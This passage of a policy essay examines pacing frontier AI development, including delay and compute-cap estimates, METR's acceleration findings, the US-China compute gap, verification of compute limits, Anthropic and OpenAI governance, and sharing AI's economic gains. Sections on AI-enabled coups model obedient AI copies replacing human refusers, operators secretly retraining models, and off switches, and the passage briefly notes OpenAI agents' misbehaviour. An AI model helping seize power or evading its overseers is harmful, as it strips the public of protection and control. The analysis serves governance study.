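of full speed, so a year of work takes about 15 months.

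Delaying a single pretraining run gains even less time. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5–7% of the delay, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. During the delay, Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning, testing new algorithms and preparing data, with AI doing much of the work. Chips reserved for pretraining can run other experiments. When the run starts, it can use what researchers have learned in the meantime, so the resulting model may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. The six weeks may still be worthwhile, since Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment.

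A limit on computing power would do more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable and use the rest to serve customers and do safety research. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without the cap spends 64% on capabilities. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a common rough assumption, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve research speed. Larsen and Dean still think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to reach a more durable agreement.

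In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) would ideally combine a compute cap with a deployment lag. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag has more effect later. They consider the choice between them close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible.

None of these estimates covers Amodei's whole plan, under which regulators could also extend the wait or block a model for longer. But Gould and Bostock are right that the measures he has put numbers on do not add up to an extra year or two. Anthropic could help test these estimates by publishing how much its research slowed during each 14-day wait.

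### How fast progress is now

These delays matter more if little time remains. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's central estimate of the speedup at a factor of 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 up to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

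The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reasonable alternatives give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

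Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that doubling overall progress requires AI to speed up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. AI improves through better software and through more computing power. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. If software used to contribute two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
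2. Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of the figure in the first step, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra's very uncertain guess is a factor of about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. She writes that if the speedup keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

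Cotra also thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating progress. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Some forecasters had expected much less acceleration, including Greenblatt, who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

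Another plausible explanation is reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's models show a similar speedup in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. METR's view should still be taken seriously because it saw evidence that the public has not. If the speedup was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, progress should continue at a steady, faster rate, whereas the rate should keep rising if AI is increasingly doing the research.

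*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.7. Falling from 0.8 to that level would take about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

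In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) thinks an ordinary explanation should be considered first. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March as the result of two years of research. The company may have fixed its problems and used up a backlog of ideas all at once. If so, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone. Measuring several more models from both companies in the same way would show which explanations are right.

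### How long the American lead could last

Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, estimates that the American lead in AI models was three to six months until recently, and thinks new restrictions could stretch it to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the upper end of the lead at nine months.

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce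 about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

China is building power stations very quickly, and Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US*, 2026) think this could help it narrow the gap with the United States. But electricity is of limited use to AI developers without chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States can control.

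Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported in October that this gave them the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, and that this was due to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A US rule that took effect on November 19 targets this practice. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

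Avi Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, argues that this advantage would let the United States slow down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could therefore slow to China's speed without losing ground and use the computing power it saved for safety and security.

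Parrack's figures allow a rough estimate of how much time the United States could gain by itself. Let t be the number of months the leading laboratory needs to reach dangerous capabilities at full speed, r its speed relative to China's, and g the American lead in months of Chinese progress. If the United States slows down until China draws level just as both reach that point,

months gained = (r − 1) × t + g

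With r = 1.9, t = 12 and g = 9, the United States gains about 20 months, which is within Amodei's year or two but far short of many years. If t is only 6 months and g is 6, it gains about 11 months. So the faster AI is improving, the less time the American advantage can provide.

China's speed might also change. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its computing power while American companies could not. If five American companies split America's ninefold advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a slower American industry would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less advanced research to steal.

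If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year under the chip rule, and Huawei can't make up the shortfall in chips, the United States can slow down for longer without losing its lead. If Chinese models keep pace, either computing power matters less than Parrack believes or chips are getting past the controls.

### The case against slowing down

The most direct drawback of a slowdown is that AI's benefits would arrive later. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years afterwards. If AI will cure most major diseases within a decade, each year of delay means that many people die who would otherwise have lived. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could reasonably reject a slowdown for this reason, and even someone who worries about catastrophe could object to a delay that does little to reduce the risk.

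Amodei opposes a full stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because leading countries can shape the rules for AI, and that the main task for democracies is to avoid wasting their lead in computing power. If China used a slowdown to catch up, the United States could have less influence over the most dangerous stage of development and perhaps face more pressure to cut corners.

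Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, but complains that nobody knows what it means in practice. He expects governments to try it eventually. If nobody works out the details now, he thinks they may adopt a flawed version in a crisis.

The American lead is also vulnerable to theft. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or the secrets behind it overnight. But this is a reason to improve security however fast development goes, and he thinks companies need extra time to do it. He also doubts that racing is always faster. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks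 might not be much slower.

The case against slowing down is strongest when the delay is long, the time isn't spent on safety, and rivals don't slow down too. A company could respond by showing what its delay achieved, for example that it fixed a fault that would otherwise have gone into the next model.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) then urged officials to raise the subject with China in September. It suggested the two governments begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing AI research.

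Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have met twice since then. After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed both measures.

When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

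The incident channel is probably the most useful result so far, because each government could learn of a dangerous failure in the other's laboratories before it spread. But the channel doesn't slow AI development, and a rule about military decisions would not limit AI research. Neither government has announced a limit on training or on AI-led research. The chip rule took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, and it may help or hinder negotiations. It gives the United States something to offer in return for a slowdown, but it also gives China a reason to rely on its own chips, which will be harder for foreigners to count.

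An early sign of progress would be one country telling the other about a serious incident before it became public. A joint text that specified a limit and how to verify compliance would be much stronger evidence.

### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Neither country will slow down for long if it suspects the other of cheating. Companies face the same problem with each other, but it is easier to solve. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any slowdown, including a waiting period, requires a full account of how companies use their computing power. Otherwise a company could obey the rule on the chips that inspectors watch and break it on the others.

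The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this accounting would work. A company would log every job on its chips, recording which person or program started it, how long it took and what data it used. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it classed as harmless. An independent auditor would check the result.

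Dean and Larsen admit that a company with a strong reason to cheat could get around this basic version. It could rent chips elsewhere or describe capabilities research as safety research, and the two often overlap. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that were 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported the permitted 15% might be using 21%, or two fifths more than the limit.

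An international auditor would need access to some of each country's most valuable secrets. Anthropic would not let METR publish details that might help other American developers, so the United States is unlikely to show such details to Chinese inspectors. A company can also face penalties at home for lying in its disclosures, but no court can punish China or the United States for lying.

The two governments could find out how serious these problems are before signing anything. Each could hide forbidden training runs among the ordinary work in one of its own data centres and see how many its auditors found, then invite the other side's auditors to try. If the auditors found nearly all the runs, the long, shared slowdown that Lifland wants would look much more practical. If they missed many, the countries would have to use cruder measures that are easier to check, such as switching chips off.

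## Who controls advanced AI and who gains from it

Even if developers got the time they need and every AI system did what its operators wanted, people would still have to decide whose orders AI follows and who receives the money it earns. Optimists commonly promise that AI will make people both richer and freer. In the threat models of AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, obedient AI instead strips most people of their power and leaves them no way to insist on a share of the wealth.

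### The promises and who would keep them

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI and to speed up economic growth while working to spread the gains. They admit that this "will not happen automatically" and that a technology like AI can concentrate power as well as broaden it. OpenAI would build the personal AGI, but the essay doesn't say who would be responsible for sharing the gains. They write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share", which doesn't guarantee anyone a share. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* sets a higher standard, a future in which everyone can have an excellent life.

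Altman and Pachocki would protect freedom mostly through wide access to AI, along with public oversight and an international organisation that could slow development. But people with equally good AI may still have very unequal power. Amodei imagines a data centre holding 100 million AI geniuses, and a country could assign ten million of them to military strategy alone. A citizen with one equally clever assistant would have far less power. Wide access may also not last, because OpenAI can imagine future periods when it has to trade away some of people's empowerment. Somebody would have to decide when such a period had begun.

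Amodei wants governments to do most of the work of sharing wealth and protecting liberty, but he doesn't fully trust them. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust entirely to either governments or companies. As an example of the risk from companies, he cites the East India Company, which grew powerful enough to behave like a state.

### Why power has depended on cooperation

Rulers and owners have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI that did those jobs would remove this check on their power.

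Suppose a plot to seize power needs n people and each independently refuses with probability r. The chance that everyone cooperates is

(1 − r)ⁿ

With 20 commanders who each have a 10% chance of refusing, the plot goes ahead only 12% of the time. Now suppose copies of a single AI model do the commanders' jobs. They will probably all respond alike, so if the model has the same 10% chance of refusing, the plot goes ahead 90% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and real commanders influence each other, so they protect the public less well than this suggests.)

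AI could also make a coup harder. If the model refused unlawful orders 99% of the time, the plot would have a 1% chance of success, far lower than with the commanders. But one person may be able to retrain or replace the model, whereas nobody can retrain 20 commanders overnight. A good outcome therefore requires somebody to decide what the model refuses and to stop its operator from secretly changing those rules.

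### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the five classes of stock that the company's share sale created. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains who holds them.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
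| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The co-founders' control hardly depends on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly 10%. If they give away 80% of that, as pledged, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the general votes. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. They lose this voting power once fewer than three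 of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

The trust is the main check on them. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are independent of management. One of them is Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. But the trust's right to elect directors is useful only if the trust uses it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board as it stood in early October, before the share sale. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

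Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks for profit, but it does much less to protect the public from the founders. The trust could replace directors who let the founders misuse a model, but only if it found out in time.

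### OpenAI's foundation

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that a special share gives the foundation this power, along with sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% and still control the board. OpenAI's articles of incorporation don't define what counts as a safety and security decision.

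The law requires the foundation to put its mission ahead of the share price, and California's attorney general can enforce that duty. The attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 on condition that the foundation kept operating as a genuine nonprofit. Bracy, whose coalition campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI, wrote in July that the attorney general was investigating the company. Investor pressure may soon increase. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public but had not decided when.

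The foundation could also help share the gains, though it had barely begun by the end of 2025. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), it gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its OpenAI holdings. The restructuring was only two months old, so later years will be a fairer test. But even the full $167 billion is only about $20 for each person on Earth, which can pay for research or vaccines but can't replace many people's wages.

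### Who may give orders to a government's AI

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement guards against a machine that chooses its own targets, but it helps less against a commander who chooses unlawful ones, because that commander is also exercising human judgment.

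Many plans to keep people in control of AI don't address the risk that someone will use it to seize power. Microsoft's draft code puts human control first, and Burnham wants people to stay in control, but an AI that obeys the leader of a coup is also under human control. Developers can partly solve this by training models to refuse to help with crimes while still accepting shutdown from their operators. A model that refuses an order but lets its operator switch it off has not seized power itself.

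Amodei wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers rather than blindly follow commands. This could mean giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch, having developers train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight, or both. Congress and the courts would have to arrange this. Amodei sets no deadline, but the arrangement would have to be in place before the armed forces can operate without most of their soldiers. If there is an off switch, the president and generals must not be able to disconnect it.

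### Whether competition spreads power

OpenAI argues that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Customers who dislike one company's AI can use another's, and a would-be dictator gains less from a powerful model if rivals have one nearly as good. But in June, Altman and Pachocki cited competition as a reason for international safety standards, because its incentives are "hard to escape". Mowshowitz sees a clear example of these incentives in Anthropic's filing, which he interprets to mean that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

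Competition can both spread power and feed a race, and the speed of progress helps determine which effect is stronger. If AI capability doubles every d months, a company with a lead of L months has AI that is better by a factor of

2^(L/d)

A race between several AI companies could end with one far ahead of all the others, because self-improvement could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. If capability doubles every six months, a company with a three-month lead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to half a month, the same lead would make its AI 64 times as capable. These doubling times are invented, and no single number captures capability.

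So far the leading American companies have stayed within a few months of each other, which supports OpenAI's claim at the current pace. A common speed limit could help keep them close. It could also protect them from new competitors if only the largest companies could afford to comply, so a regulator would have to keep the cost of entry down.

Competition between companies gives little protection against a government that can command all of them. It may also speed up gradual disempowerment by pushing firms to automate.

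### What has happened to jobs and pay

The latest American figures don't show mass unemployment. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, but that employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add over 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force had also shrunk by a million in a year.

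That matters because the official rate counts only people who are looking for work. There were 6.9 million unemployed people in November, which implies a labour force of about 172.5 million. If the missing million had stayed and failed to find jobs, the rate would have been

(6.9 + 1) ÷ (172.5 + 1) ≈ 4.6%

This is slightly higher than the year before. It is an extreme assumption because many people retired, and one economist Carbonaro quotes also points to immigration. One economist told Carbonaro the report was "a shocker", while another, quoted by Rainey, called it "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one.

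Hourly wages rose by 3.0% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less. The effect on how workers and owners divide income depends on productivity as well. Roughly,

growth in workers' share = growth in real hourly pay − growth in output per hour

If output per hour rose by 2% (an invented figure), workers' share would fall by about 2.7%, for example from 60% of income to 58.4%. Wages exclude benefits, and employers' health insurance costs rose by 6.4%, so total pay may have done better than wages. None of these figures isolates AI's effect. Rainey notes that investment in AI helped manufacturing add jobs, while employment in insurance fell for the thirteenth month in a row for reasons the report doesn't identify.

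Studies that follow individual workers are better at finding causes. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

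Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that large language models had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Both results could be right if employers hire fewer beginners but keep existing staff on the same pay, or if Danish employers behave differently from American ones.

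These two studies largely predate agents that can finish a day's work alone, so they can't show what such agents will do. Repeating them with data from 2026 and 2027 would be more informative, especially if researchers compared similar firms that adopted agents at different times and tracked profits as well as wages.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

OpenAI published its economic proposals on April 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder lists proposals for higher capital gains taxes on top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, trials of a four-day week without a pay cut, and a public wealth fund. *OpenAI proposes robot taxes wealth fund four day work week* adds a tax on automated labour. The reasoning is that governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so they would lose money just as more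 people needed help.

The wealth fund would own shares in AI companies and other businesses and give every American a stake in their growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that if machines produce more of the wealth, most of it will go to whoever owns the machines, so people need to become owners. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* objects that the fund would operate through "vague mechanisms".

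The size of the fund matters as much as the mechanism:

fund needed = number of people × yearly payment ÷ yearly return

The fund would need $85 trillion, about 500 times the OpenAI Foundation's holdings, to pay 340 million Americans $10,000 a year from a 4% return. It could grow that large only if AI made the economy much bigger or the government kept adding money. It would also have to buy shares early, because if the government waited until AI companies were already very valuable, it would have to pay for the gains it wanted to share.

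A publicly owned investment fund doesn't guarantee payments to residents. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could vote the governor out and didn't need the dividend to live on, but people who depended on such a payment would need stronger legal protection.

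Amodei would start with measures that keep people in work, including training grants and wage insurance. If someone loses a job that paid $80,000 and takes one that pays $50,000, full wage insurance pays the $30,000 difference. Someone who can't find any job would get nothing from it and would need a basic income instead. Amodei also suggests universal capital accounts, which would give people investments.

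| Proposal | Who would have to act | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance and incentives to keep staff | National governments | How much to pay, and for how long |
| Basic income | National governments, using taxes on AI companies or capital gains | How much job loss would trigger it |
| Taxes on capital and automated labour | US Congress | What counts as automated labour |
| Public wealth fund | US government, with AI companies helping to start it | How much each company must contribute |
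| Four-day week | Employers | Who pays if output falls |
| Support for work that AI augments | Governments, through taxes and what they buy | Which products qualify |
| Personal AGI for everyone on Earth | OpenAI | Who pays for people who can't afford it |

Responsibility is clearest for the taxes and wage insurance, since only a legislature can pass them, but no legislature has promised to. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. Anthropic says it will commit substantial money to its framework for job losses.

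Almost nobody is responsible for supporting people in countries without large AI companies. An American wealth fund would pay Americans, not call-centre workers in Manila who lost their jobs to AI. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to share AI's benefits through trade and faster drug approval, but he doesn't say who would replace lost incomes abroad. OpenAI can keep its promise to benefit all of humanity only if some government or company takes on the cost of replacing those incomes.

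### What evidence could settle

Evidence could settle much of the dispute about jobs. If total employment and workers' share of income don't fall for several years in the firms that use AI most, governments will have less need for a basic income. If both fall while profits rise, and displaced workers don't find comparable jobs elsewhere, the case for new taxes and public ownership will be much stronger.

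The political question is harder to test, but oil states offer some evidence about governments that don't depend on taxpayers. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely than other dictatorships to become democracies. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one and saves much of the money in a public fund. This suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before AI income arrives. The comparison is imperfect because oil states still need soldiers and officials.

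Other parts of the dispute are about values. Suppose one policy would make the owners of AI a thousand times as rich and everyone else twice as rich, while another would make the owners three times as rich and everyone else 1.5 times as rich. Someone who cares only about living standards should choose the first. Someone who thinks extreme wealth buys political power, or is unfair in itself, may choose the second. Researchers could measure how much power the wealth would buy, but not how unfair it would be.

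People also disagree about whether living comfortably on a dividend would be a good life. Amodei considers meaning, purpose and agency more important than income, and he is optimistic that people can find them without being better than AI at anything, noting that people still devote their lives to chess. Altman and Pachocki say that automating everything would be unfulfilling as well as dangerous, and they expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing. Surveys could show how people feel after they stop working, but anyone who values self-rule for its own sake would still be troubled by a contented population with no say in its government.

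The choice between racing and central control depends on both facts and values. Researchers can try to estimate how much a single, closely supervised AI project would reduce the risk of losing control of AI and raise the risk of a dictatorship. Two people who accepted the same estimates could still choose differently if only one thought a permanent dictatorship was nearly as bad as extinction.
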